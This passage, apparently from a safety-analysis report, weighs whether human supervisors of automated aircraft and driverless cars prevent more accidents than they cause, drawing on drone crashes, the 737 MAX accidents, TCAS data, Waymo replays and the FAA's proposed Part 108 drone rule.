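A similar sequence had destroyed WK031 at West Wales Airport in October 2014. According to a user-written database entry, Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 181240* (2015), the crew selected Master Override in worsening weather to prevent an automatic abort. FlightGlobal's *Crashed Watchkeeper thought it had landed* explains that turbulence then led the computer to register a touchdown in mid-air. The drone dived from a height of 10 to 15 feet above the runway, according to IBTimes UK's *Oops! Multi-million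 pound UK Army surveillance drone crashed due to computer glitch*. The crew's display showed that it had landed, and they learned of the crash from a radio call.

WK031 would probably have gone around without the override. The WK006 investigators wrote that WK031's software had started checking for a touchdown at a height of 20 metres instead of one. Under Master Override, the software does this when it detects a problem with the laser altimeters. The same problem should trigger an abort if the override is off.

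Both crashes required a software fault and an override, so they do not fit neatly into the break-even formula, which treats accidents from failures and accidents from interventions as separate. The WK006 investigators counted the faulty landing logic as a cause, along with the cloud and the use of the altimeters at that height, and recommended changing the software. With correct software, the same override might have done no harm.

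### Landing a drone after both engines stopped

The Tekever AR5 is a drone with two piston engines and a maximum weight of 180 kilograms. On 29 December 2020, one was circling at 600 feet over Lydd Airport in Kent when both engines stopped. It could not restart them in the air. A pilot standing beside the runway holding a radio controller noticed that the nose had dropped more than usual and that he could no longer hear the engines. He moved the throttles, got no response, took control and glided the drone to the runway without damage.

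Four people in the control room were also responsible for the flight, but none noticed an alarm, according to the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, AAIB (2021). They realised something was wrong when the drone left its expected track because the pilot outside was already flying it. They noticed only then that both engines showed zero revolutions. The operator later found that its software could produce so many warnings in normal flight that crews might ignore them or turn them off.

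This case only weakly supports remote supervision, because the person who saved the drone could see and hear it, had manual controls, and had long experience flying large model aircraft. He began to steer 17 seconds after the engines received the command to stop, and took full control 11 seconds later. A supervisor in a distant control room might have noticed the problem too late, and could not have flown the glide without a control stick.

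It is also unclear whether the drone would have crashed without him. Under the operator's safety plan, the drone would try to land in a preselected area after a double engine failure. The AAIB does not estimate how well that would have worked from 600 feet near the coast.

The fault itself probably arose in the radio link that let the pilot intervene. The link carried an ignition setting to the autopilot 50 times a second, and a single value above a threshold would stop both engines. Electrical noise inside the drone probably corrupted one of these values. The autopilot ignored the link when the pilot's transmitter was out of range, so this failure could happen only when he was close enough to take over.

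Without the link, the engines would probably have kept running and the drone would not have needed rescuing, so the equipment for human control probably both caused the emergency and resolved it. The unsupervised failure rate (p) should therefore exclude failures caused by the supervisor's equipment, because including them would overstate the benefit of having a supervisor.

The link may still have been worthwhile, since it also let the pilot control the drone if the control room lost contact. Engineers could make the link safer without removing the pilot. After a similar shutdown during a ground test six months earlier, the operator had developed software that required ten consecutive commands to stop the engines, but it had not yet installed the update on this drone. It updated the whole fleet after the incident.

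### Ending a flight to protect people below

An intervention can improve safety even when it destroys the aircraft. On 11 December 2025, a navigation fault took an experimental drone outside its permitted area over Salisbury Plain. According to the AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J, UAS registration N-A*, the operators ended the flight after confirming that the drone was over a safe area.

Such a command failed in a 2019 accident near Gatwick. The pilot of a 95-kilogram drone lost control during a demonstration, and the kill switch did not work. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick, and stayed up until its battery ran out. It came down about 40 metres from a group of houses, according to Silicon UK's *Drone ‘Entered Gatwick Airspace’ After Losing Control*.

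The formula would not count the Salisbury Plain intervention as a rescue because the drone still crashed. It would credit the operators only if it weighted each accident by the harm done. Weighting accidents this way matters most for drones, because the main danger is to people on the ground or in other aircraft.

An engine-cut command is therefore hard to judge from one accident. WK050 would have survived if its crew had been unable to cut the engine, but the people near Gatwick would have been safer if the pilot's engine-cut command had worked. The new navigation software for the Salisbury Plain drone may be a partial solution, because it can switch to other sources of position data when one fails. That should make it less likely that anyone needs to cut the engine to end a flight.

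### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2018, two Lion Air crews faced the same fault in the same Boeing 737 MAX on consecutive flights, and only the first survived. The plane's MCAS software could push the nose down by adjusting the horizontal part of the tail, and it relied on one sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A faulty replacement sensor made this angle seem dangerously steep, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

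The crew that flew from Bali to Jakarta on 28 October noticed the tail trim moving by itself. They switched off its electric motor, adjusted the trim with a hand-operated wheel, and completed the flight. An off-duty third pilot was also in the cockpit. If nobody had acted, MCAS would probably have flown the aircraft into the ground or sea.

The next morning, another crew took off in the same aircraft. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with a switch on his control column, but did not turn off the motor. After he handed control to the first officer, the corrections became too short to keep the nose up. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The crew's intervention delayed the accident by several minutes rather than causing it.

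In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew met the same kind of MCAS failure. They switched off the motor but left the engines close to takeoff power, and the aircraft was soon flying too fast for them to turn the wheel by hand. They apparently switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. American and French investigators objected that the Ethiopian accident report did not cover the crew's performance adequately. However, the crew was attempting a difficult recovery from a failure that the software had caused.

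The three cases show that a crew's ability to rescue an aircraft can vary greatly even when the fault is almost the same. One rescue in three attempts doesn't mean that crews would save a third of such flights, because the first Lion Air crew had an extra pilot in the cockpit and the Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS from the earlier accident.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted push from MCAS. It later changed the software to compare two sensors and to limit how often and how strongly MCAS could act. A rescue can lead to a fix that makes similar rescues unnecessary, provided that engineers hear about it and can correct the fault. Before that change, the successful recovery depended on switching off a faulty automatic function and flying by hand, which a supervisor without manual controls could not do.

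### Kinds of intervention error

These accidents involve different errors, which affect different parts of the break-even calculation.

| Error | Example | Main effect | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief about what the aircraft is doing | WK050, if the pilot thought it was still on the ground | More mistaken interventions (higher f) | Show clearly when the aircraft starts a go-around |
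| Disabling a protection | WK031 and WK006 | More harm from each mistaken intervention (higher c) | Explain the abort before allowing an override |
| Correct diagnosis but poor execution | Ethiopian Airlines | Fewer rescues (lower r) | Practise the whole recovery, including speed control |

False beliefs are especially dangerous because the supervisor may carry out the intended action perfectly. More practice at pressing the engine-cut control would not have helped the WK050 pilot. A better display might have, but displays can also cause the error. The WK031 crew believed that the drone had landed because the computer indicated that it had.

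Unlike other mistakes, disabling a protection may do no harm until the fault it guards against occurs. WK006 would have landed safely under Master Override if no false touchdown had occurred. A crew that had used the override several times without harm might reasonably conclude that the protection was unnecessary.

When a supervisor carries out an intervention poorly, it usually fails to save a flight that was already in danger. But a supervisor could also mishandle a harmless fault and cause an accident.

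### Why accident reports cannot give rates

Accidents are usually investigated, but a successful rescue often leaves no evidence except a landed aircraft. The AAIB did investigate the undamaged Tekever drone. However, few people outside the airline would have heard of the Lion Air rescue if the aircraft had been repaired overnight. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the crew's log entry omitted the continuous stall warning and the decision to switch off the trim motor, so the next crew and the maintenance staff lacked information that might have helped them.

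Suppose, with invented figures, that supervisors prevent 20 accidents and cause four. Investigators report on all four accidents that supervisors caused but only one in ten of those they prevented. The published reports would cover four accidents caused and two prevented, so supervisors would seem to cause twice as many accidents as they prevent, when they actually prevent five times as many as they cause.

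Harmless mistakes are also likely to go unreported. The WK006 crew's repeated landing command, which sent the drone the wrong way for a few seconds, appears in a published report only because the drone crashed two approaches later. Without knowing how many such mistakes end safely, analysts cannot calculate how often interventions are mistaken or how likely a mistake is to cause an accident.

Knowing how an event ended can also distort judgement, because it makes the ending seem more predictable, as the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975. The pilot who cut WK050's engine had just watched the drone land long, veer off course and fail to stop, and had little reason to trust it to climb away. Yet the decision looks plainly wrong to anyone who knows that the climb would have succeeded. The same bias can make a rescue look more necessary than it was. Because the Tekever pilot landed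 the drone safely, people can easily forget that it might have managed a forced landing by itself.

Decisions not to intervene are harder still to assess. On 20 December 2025, a small turboprop with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet over Colorado. It landed itself using Garmin's Autoland, which can fly an aircraft to an airport in an emergency. Autoland can start when somebody presses a button, or automatically after a sustained emergency descent. The Air Current reports that it apparently started automatically in this case. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quotes the US aviation regulator as saying that the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control.

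The operator said that the pilots were not incapacitated and deliberately left Autoland in control, according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*. Investigators had not confirmed this account. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* reported soon after the landing that US accident investigators were still deciding whether to open an investigation. Even if the account is correct, two alert pilots could probably have landed the aircraft themselves, so the flight does not show that leaving Autoland in control prevented an accident.

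Some records allow a more direct comparison because they include both the human and the automatic response to the same danger. Examples are those of the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, and of a 2018 collision in which a Waymo test driver took over from a self-driving car and hit a motorcycle.

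## Records that compare human and automatic responses

Airliners carry a system that issues instructions for avoiding a collision, but pilots usually fly the manoeuvre themselves. Radar stations record both the instruction and the aircraft's response, so researchers can compare the two in more than a thousand cases.

### Pilots and collision warnings

The Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) exchanges radio signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft to estimate how soon each one could come close. If that time falls below a limit, which ranges from 15 seconds near the ground to 35 seconds at high altitude, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend, level off or limit vertical speed. When two aircraft both carry TCAS, their units coordinate by radio so that the instructions are compatible.

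EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, expects pilots to obey collision-avoidance advisories at once unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The latest figures in its *ACAS Guide* (2025) come from radar recordings made in the late 2010s. Pilots were correctly following 55% of first advisories after eight seconds and 54% after 12 seconds. In the other cases, they didn't respond, responded too weakly or too strongly, or flew in the wrong direction.

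These percentages depend on how strictly researchers score the pilots' responses. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, scored 1,176 advisories in two ways. By the stricter method, which checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed, FlightGlobal reported that only 38% of responses were correct after eight seconds and 33% were in the opposite direction. A pilot in level flight who reacts after the standard five seconds and manoeuvres at the standard rate needs another 3.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute, so a pilot who responds exactly to the standard could fail this test. The 55% figure comes from the second method, which allows for reaction time and for aircraft that were climbing when they received an advisory to descend.

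Few of these disobeyed advisories came close to ending in a collision. The aircraft passed within 400 feet vertically and 0.4 nautical miles horizontally of each other in only 1.1% of cases. Many advisories go to aircraft that are climbing or descending fast but would have levelled off at their assigned altitude anyway. A pilot who ignores one of these is usually right that there was no danger, but EUROCONTROL warns that pilots cannot tell in real time whether an advisory is false.

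Michalski and Drozdowski found that aircraft passed further apart vertically when pilots followed the advisory correctly than when they did not. They did not investigate why pilots failed to comply. On about 0.6% of flights above 10,000 feet, crews had no advisory to follow because TCAS was in a mode that announces traffic but gives no instructions. EUROCONTROL believes that most of those crews had selected this mode by mistake.

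### The risk ratio

Analysts judge whether a collision-avoidance system improves safety by its risk ratio, which is the risk of collision with the system in use divided by the risk without it. A ratio of 0% means that the system removes all the risk, and 100% means that it makes no difference. The ratio includes both collisions that the system fails to prevent (unresolved risk) and collisions that it causes between aircraft that would have passed safely (induced risk).

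The same measure works for a supervisor. Dividing the accident rate of a supervised aircraft by its unsupervised failure rate gives

risk ratio = (1 − r) + (1 − p)fc / p

The first term is the unresolved risk and the second is the induced risk. Break-even is a ratio of 100%.

EUROCONTROL estimates from modelling that TCAS would cut the risk of collision to 4.9% of what it would be without the system, a reduction by a factor of about 20. This figure covers only the logic that chooses the manoeuvre. In practice, how pilots respond affects the system's performance more than anything else.

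SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, a European study from 2011, modelled what would happen if the autopilot flew the manoeuvre instead of the pilot. Airbus, which had already put such a function on some of its aircraft, was one of the study's reviewers. The model assumes that 20% of pilots ignore advisories, with more doing so at low altitude. The table gives the results when every aircraft with TCAS also has the automatic function. The function begins the manoeuvre after the stated delay and accelerates the aircraft vertically at 0.25 g.

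| Who flies the manoeuvre | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Typical pilots, 20% ignoring advisories | 33.2% |
| Autopilot after 4 seconds, but not for pilots who ignore advisories | 30.9% |
| Autopilot after 4 seconds, always | 12.5% |
| Autopilot after 7 seconds, but not for pilots who ignore advisories | 38.6% |
| Autopilot after 7 seconds, always | 22.9% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the autopilot responding to every advisory, and little comes from its more precise flying. If pilots blocked the autopilot as often as they now ignore advisories, airlines would keep only about a ninth of the benefit. Even a slow autopilot that always responds does better than typical pilots.

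A slow autopilot that some pilots still block does worse than the pilots alone. TCAS sometimes strengthens or reverses its first instruction as the aircraft converge, and the autopilot would take seven seconds to respond to each change.

The model may overstate the risk of letting pilots refuse advisories. Within each altitude band, its simulated pilots are equally likely to ignore an advisory however dangerous the encounter is. Real pilots might mostly ignore advisories in harmless encounters, for example when they can see the other aircraft passing well clear. But they might also misidentify the aircraft they see or be too overloaded to respond, in which case ignored advisories could be more common in dangerous encounters.

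### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The only controller on duty for that airspace was working at two screens in Zurich and noticed the conflict late. He told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.

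The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. In the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out the TCAS command to climb, but the crew kept following the controller, who repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. German investigators concluded that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS.

Without TCAS, the controller's instruction would probably have prevented the collision, because the Boeing would have stayed level and the Tupolev would have passed below it. The instruction became fatal because the Boeing was also descending, on a TCAS instruction the controller didn't know about. A supervisor who orders a new altitude while an autonomous aircraft is avoiding traffic could cause the same kind of accident.

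International rules now require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if a controller instructs them otherwise. According to EUROCONTROL, a newer system called ACAS Xa provides about 47% more safety benefit than TCAS when one of the pilots does not follow the advisory.

For remotely piloted aircraft, EUROCONTROL describes a system that alerts the pilot and suggests a manoeuvre, then flies one itself if the pilot does not respond. The aircraft therefore still has some protection if the pilot is inattentive. But the pilot can order the system to stop the manoeuvre, so a mistaken pilot could cancel a correct one.

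### Software that overrides fighter pilots

Some US fighters have an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) that intervenes when the pilot is about to hit the ground. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system.

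Lockheed Martin credits the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives totals of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, perhaps because the two counts end on different dates. In one case, a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn and his F-16 dived towards the ground. The system began to pull the aircraft up, and he regained consciousness during the recovery.

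These totals are plausible given how often F-16s used to crash this way. DefenceTalk quotes a test team member as saying that 34 such crashes killed 24 people between 1992 and 2004, a rate of two to three crashes a year. The laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98% of them is less certain, since it requires knowing about every crash the system could not have prevented.

Auto GCAS acts only when the pilot has almost no time left to recover, so its saves are more credible than many human ones. When someone diverts an aircraft half an hour before a predicted failure, the failure might never have happened even without the diversion.

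Acting late also reduces needless interventions, known as nuisance activations. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Pilots deliberately fly low, and a system that often pulled them up without reason would disrupt their work and encourage them to switch it off. Lockheed Martin lists the saves but not the nuisance activations or the number of flights, so readers cannot work out from its figures how often the system intervenes by mistake.

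A supervisor on the ground would have to decide earlier than the software, because they would need time to notice the danger, understand it and send a command. Doomed and safe flights are harder to tell apart at that stage, so even with equally good information, the supervisor would have to interrupt more safe flights than the software to make the same number of rescues.

The fighter pilot can override the pull-up. This is useful if the map is wrong, but a disoriented pilot could cancel a correct manoeuvre. The saves show that software can prevent a well-defined kind of human error, but not how well it would handle its own failures, which a supervisor of an autonomous aircraft would be there to catch.

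### Landing military drones by hand and automatically

US forces have landed large drones both manually and automatically. Air Force pilots landed the Predator by hand from a ground station, mainly using a camera in its nose. The Army's Gray Eagle, a related aircraft from the same manufacturer, lands automatically. It is hard to compare their accident records fairly as a test of human control.

Kevin Williams, a researcher at the US Federal Aviation Administration, reviewed military drone accidents in 2004. Human factors played a part in nearly half of the accidents involving the Army's Hunter, which a pilot beside the runway landed by radio control. Those human-factor accidents most often involved landing errors. For the smaller Shadow, which landed automatically, human factors played a part in about a fifth of accidents.

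This suggests that automatic landing removes a common kind of error. However, these figures are shares of accidents, not rates, so they also depend on how many accidents have other causes. Suppose people cause five accidents per 100,000 flight hours with each of two drones. If other causes add five accidents for the first drone and 20 for the second over the same hours, human error accounts for half of the first drone's accidents and a fifth of the second's, even though people cause accidents at the same rate with both.

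The landings also differ in ways that have little to do with who controls them. A heavier drone may land faster, and one with long, light wings is more easily upset by gusts. The Air Force assigned trained pilots to its Predators, while the Army used enlisted operators. Some units flew from long permanent runways and others from short strips near the fighting. Crews may also have taken manual control mainly when the weather was bad or something had already failed, which would make manual landings look more dangerous than they are.

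Accidents involving automatic systems need the same scrutiny. The Watchkeeper crashes described earlier happened during automatic landings, but two of them would not have happened if the crew had not disabled a protection. Faulty software and the crew's action both contributed to those two crashes, so recording only one of them as the cause would be misleading.

A comparison within a single type of aircraft would be much more informative than comparing the Hunter with the Shadow. The Air Force later added automatic takeoff and landing to the Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, so a study could compare the Reaper's accidents per 10,000 landings before and after that change, at the same bases and in similar weather. This would still measure the effect of replacing a pilot who flies the landing, rather than a supervisor who can only order the aircraft to go around.

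### Replaying what a driverless car would have done

Driverless-car companies have tried to measure the human supervisor's effect directly. When a test driver takes control, the company can run a counterfactual replay, which simulates what the software would have done if the driver had not intervened.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) explains how Waymo, Wing's sister company for driverless cars, simulates what a car would have done if its driver had not taken over. Engineers give the simulation the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the driver took over, along with the recorded sensor data. They run the software version that was in the car at the time and check whether the car's simulated path crosses anyone else's recorded path.

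A crossed path does not necessarily mean a collision, because other people would have reacted to the simulated car. For example, the software might start to slow down for a pedestrian who is only standing near a crossing, and the test driver might take over and keep going. The driver behind had no reason to brake in the recording, so the first replay might show that driver hitting the slower simulated car. Waymo therefore replaces that driver's recorded movement with a model of how a person would brake or swerve, and runs the replay again.

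The data cover 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix in 2019 with a test driver, and 65,000 miles driven with nobody at the wheel in 2019 and 2020. There were 18 actual contacts with other vehicles or people. The replays produced another 29 that would have happened if test drivers had not taken over. None of the 47 was life-threatening.

At least one of the actual contacts happened with no test driver. If the other 17 would also have happened without one, test drivers prevented 29 of 46 contacts, or about 63%. That is a fairly high rate, at least for 2019 software.

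The share of contacts that test drivers prevented varied by type. In 14 of the 18 actual contacts, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo, often while it was stationary. Of the 29 simulated contacts, 14 involved vehicles turning or crossing, nine were sideswipes, and only two were rear-end collisions. Test drivers apparently helped most when they could see another driver about to turn or change lanes, and could do little about a car approaching from behind.

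Schwall and colleagues also found that more than 99.9% of takeovers had no simulated contact, so there must have been more than 29,000 takeovers for the 29 simulated contacts. Most of these takeovers were not mistakes, because drivers often take over for reasons unrelated to safety. But if one takeover in 1,000 had caused a contact, drivers would have caused at least as many contacts as they prevented.

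The replays have several weaknesses. Waymo owns the models of human behaviour and had a commercial interest in the results. Its models gave only one response in each situation, although real drivers differ in how quickly they react. Schwall and colleagues call the simulations "informative, but not definitive". Waymo used replays to estimate collision rates when deciding whether its cars were ready to drive alone, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). It checked the simulations with closed-track tests and considered neither simulation nor real driving sufficient by itself.

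### A test driver who hit a motorcyclist

In October 2018, a Waymo test driver was travelling along El Camino Real in Mountain View, California, when a car on the left moved abruptly towards the Waymo's lane. The driver took control and quickly moved into the lane on the right, which a motorcyclist had just entered to overtake. The Waymo's rear bumper hit the motorcycle and injured its rider.

The software had been tracking both the car and the motorcycle, according to Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving*, written by its chief executive. In the company's replay, Waymo's car slowed, moved slightly within its lane and avoided both vehicles. If that is correct, the takeover was a mistake that caused an accident.

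This is Waymo's own replay, which its chief executive published to reassure people after one of the company's cars injured someone. The account does not include the data outsiders would need to repeat the replay. The result also depends on what the car on the left would have done if the Waymo had stayed in its lane. Still, the explanation is believable because the driver was looking at the car ahead, while the software could monitor every direction at once.

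Measuring the test drivers' full effect would require a count of accidents like this one, in which the takeover ended in a contact but the replay did not. The totals of 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts show how many contacts the drivers may have prevented, but not how many they caused.

### Remote assistants and school buses

Waymo's driverless cars can send a request for advice to a person in a control centre. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. In December 2025, after Texas officials had reported at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, Waymo recalled its cars to update the software, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

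On 12 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody on board stopped in Austin for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. This account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

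The assistant answered a question from the car, rather than overriding it, after the car had already done the right thing. The car would have needed no advice if it had waited for the bus to put away its stop arms. Asking for help gave a person the chance to turn a correct decision into a wrong one. The same could happen if an aircraft chose a safe landing site and then asked a supervisor to confirm it.

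But the software alone was not a safe alternative, since Waymo had recalled it for passing school buses. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop, so the assistant's mistake does not show that a human driver would have done better. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the incident or why the assistant gave the wrong answer. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

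The problem continued after the January incidents. Talk1370 reported that the NTSB was investigating another Waymo vehicle for illegally passing an Austin school bus, this time on 25 March. School Bus Fleet reported that a US Senate investigation has raised broader concerns about how companies use remote assistants. None of this establishes how often assistants are wrong. To determine that, investigators would need to know how many questions the assistants answered correctly, and they would need replays of what the cars would have done without an answer.

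Remote staff also do work other than correcting the car's driving. According to the NTSB, after a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica, a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The child reported minor injuries. An autonomous aircraft would need someone to do similar work after an emergency landing, even if that person had no authority to intervene in flight.

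### Why a car is easier to supervise

The Austin car could wait for an answer because it had stopped. The NTSB notes that a car with this level of automation should be able to handle failures and stop safely without a driver. Stopping can be dangerous on a fast road or a railway crossing, but on most city streets it gives a remote assistant time to look again or ask a colleague.

An aircraft in flight cannot wait as safely as a stopped car. A delivery drone can hover for a while, but an air taxi has little battery to spare for hovering, and an aeroplane has to keep moving. Stopping to request human help suits a car, but the same design could use up an aircraft's safety margin. An aircraft needs a plan to carry out if nobody answers, such as a collision-avoidance manoeuvre or a landing at a site it has already checked.

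Many of Waymo's contacts were also minor bumps, whereas a similar contact between two aircraft could kill everyone on board. A test driver's rescue rate for bumps therefore cannot be used as a supervisor's rescue rate for crashes. A supervisor on the ground also lacks the direct view, steering wheel and brakes that the test driver had.

The two kinds of evidence agree better on sudden dangers. The driver in Mountain View, like a pilot responding to TCAS, had a few seconds to act and could not check everything around the vehicle. A remote pilot would find that task no easier, and the radio link would add a delay.

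Aviation companies could use the replay method, and in some ways it would be easier for them because aircraft usually have fewer vehicles nearby and many follow published routes. But Waymo had to simulate only a few seconds after each takeover. If a supervisor diverts an air taxi, engineers must simulate the rest of the original flight, including changes in wind, traffic, battery charge and the availability of the landing site. Small errors in any of these could change whether the simulated aircraft arrives safely. Replays of collision avoidance would be more trustworthy because an average resolution advisory lasts only 25 seconds.

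## What regulators and manufacturers let supervisors do

Aviation regulators can't wait for replays of thousands of flights before deciding what supervisors may do. Their rules, and the limits that manufacturers build into workstations, amount to expert judgements about human intervention, whose value depends on the evidence behind them.

### The US proposal for drones flown out of sight

In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. It would cover work such as parcel delivery, farming and aerial surveys, mostly below 400 feet, with drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds. An "operations supervisor" would be responsible for the company's whole operation. A "flight coordinator" would watch the aircraft in flight, which is the role this report calls supervisor. Railway Age's *FAA, TSA Eye ‘Beyond Visual Line of Sight’ Drone Operations Rule*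 quotes the FAA as saying that the coordinator would "intervene to ensure safe conditions, if necessary".

The coordinator would have limited means of intervening. The proposal would require "simplified user interaction". According to its explanation of that requirement, quoted by the drone news site DroneXL, manufacturers could not give the coordinator pedals, a stick, a throttle or a joystick. They could provide buttons, knobs or a touchscreen, but only for simple commands such as a change of speed, altitude or heading.

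Coordinators would need at least five hours' experience with the particular model in the previous 12 months, but no pilot's certificate or medical certificate. Five hours with a drone that seldom fails will probably include no real failures. The requirement might therefore reduce mistaken interventions by keeping coordinators familiar with normal flight, but it would do little to prepare them for rescues unless companies added simulated failures.

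FAA documents differ on whether a drone needs a coordinator. The FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* (beyond visual line of sight) lists a coordinator among the required positions. The FAA's *Drone Integration Concept of Operations* (2025) mentions coordinators only "if necessitated by the aircraft design". DroneXL also reads the proposal as requiring a coordinator only for some designs. On that reading, a drone could fly with nobody monitoring it if the manufacturer's instructions did not call for a coordinator and the FAA accepted them. The manufacturer would decide first whether a person is useful. It knows the aircraft best, but its customers would save on wages if it decided against a coordinator.

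The final rule may differ. Ryan reported on 3 December 2026 that a White House office had been reviewing it since July and that the legal deadline for issuing it was 7 December. The FAA had reopened public comments in January with a notice titled *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*. The notice covered right of way and the equipment that makes aircraft electronically visible to each other, so it doesn't indicate whether the coordinator's powers will change.

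### The FAA's reasons for relying on technology

The FAA's concept of operations gives several reasons for moving responsibility from people to systems, and from individual pilots to companies. Many drones are highly automated and don't need constant attention. The industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention, partly because nobody is on board to take control. Drones and their operations also vary too much for one national pilot's test to suit them all.

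These are reasons not to require a conventional pilot, but they do not show that a supervisor would make the drones less safe. An industry's reliance on technology does not prove that the reliance is justified. Without a pilot on board, one kind of rescue is impossible, but a person on the ground may still be able to perform others.

The FAA places drones at the low-risk end of what it calls a safety continuum because they carry no people and usually weigh far less than piloted aircraft. It therefore proposes lighter oversight and would let manufacturers show that their drones are airworthy by meeting standards agreed within the industry.

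Less harmful crashes do not change the break-even failure rate, because the harm that supervisors prevent and the harm they cause shrink in the same proportion. But a supervisor's wages then buy less safety, and a regulator can reasonably accept weaker proof before allowing a new kind of operation. Neither of these last two points applies well to an air taxi with passengers.

The FAA acknowledges that it lacks some of the evidence it would like. It describes a "chicken-or-egg" problem in which it needs operational data to write reasonable rules, but operators need rules before they can fly at scale. Part 108 therefore rests partly on what the FAA expects the data to show.

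Some evidence could come from tests in which engineers make a drone fail on purpose. Criteria proposed for the Optimus 1-EX drone in the Federal Register (2020), the US government's official journal, included such tests. The drone would have to stay under control and inside its permitted area after any probable failure of the motors, radio link, satellite navigation or control station. The manufacturer would have to test each failure at the most critical point of flight, with one pilot looking after as many aircraft as the design allowed.

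The link and control-station tests come close to measuring how the aircraft performs without a supervisor. In the other tests, the drone may survive because of its software or because of the pilot, so a pass doesn't establish whether the pilot was needed. Engineers could find out by repeating the test with the pilot's commands disabled. Each test also begins with a real failure, so it can show the pilot rescuing that drone but not interrupting it needlessly. But the pilot's other drones would be flying normally, so an examiner could count needless commands sent to them.

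### Objections from drone operators and pilots

Industry associations asked the FAA to recognise the safety records of operators who already have special permission to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight, according to DLA Piper. Pilots could take direct control on those flights, so the records may show that the drones and pilots were safe together, but not how much the pilots contributed or whether the same drones would have been safer without them.

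A counter-proposal in DroneXL (2025) would keep most of Part 108 and add a separate route for low-risk flights under a certificated remote pilot. The pilot would steer the drone with an ordinary controller, or the drone would follow a simple pre-programmed route. The proposal would always require "a pilot in the loop" for these flights. It mostly concerns drones that depend on a pilot, so even if it is right about them, it offers little evidence about whether drones that can fly by themselves need one.

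Drone U's *Part 108*, from a training company, addresses the dispute more directly. It recommends that automation take priority but that pilots or supervisors keep manual override "in degraded conditions". This would limit manual control to the flights most likely to need rescue, so supervisors could endanger fewer flights that would otherwise be safe. But either the software or the supervisor has to decide when conditions are degraded. If the software decides, the supervisor will have no override when it wrongly classifies its own condition as normal. If the supervisor decides, they can effectively override at any time. In both cases, the supervisor would be flying by hand in the hardest conditions with little practice.

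Pilots of conventional aircraft worry that a drone might hit them. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) joined other groups in asking the FAA to certify key Part 108 personnel, and FLYING reports pilots' concerns about relaxed training and oversight for drone operators. Certification would probably make supervisors better at their job without giving them more authority. It could both raise the rescue rate and reduce mistakes, which a change to the controls seldom does.

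Green, a critic quoted in the aviation news outlet AIN (2020), makes a more general objection. He argues that designers who treat flying as a closed system prepare for only "a narrow set of anticipated threats". He also argues that a person taught only to operate within set limits will be unprepared when the weather or the flight computer goes beyond them. If he is right, giving a supervisor more controls would not be enough, because a supervisor trained on the designers' list of failures would be unprepared for those the designers did not anticipate.

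### Rules that keep a pilot in charge

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for international flights, requires a remote pilot to be responsible for drones that share airspace with airliners. Its standards for remotely piloted aircraft exclude autonomous aircraft, which it defines as those that do not allow a pilot to intervene in the management of the flight. Boeing's planned air taxi is not autonomous by that definition, because its supervisor can redirect it.

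In a 2011 circular, ICAO said the remote pilot's functions are essential for the aircraft to behave safely and predictably among other traffic and under air traffic control. This argument is more about coordination than rescues. A controller who tells an aircraft to turn needs to know that it will. A supervisor can provide that assurance by passing on the instruction, without being able to override anything else. Software that accepts the instruction directly could provide it too.

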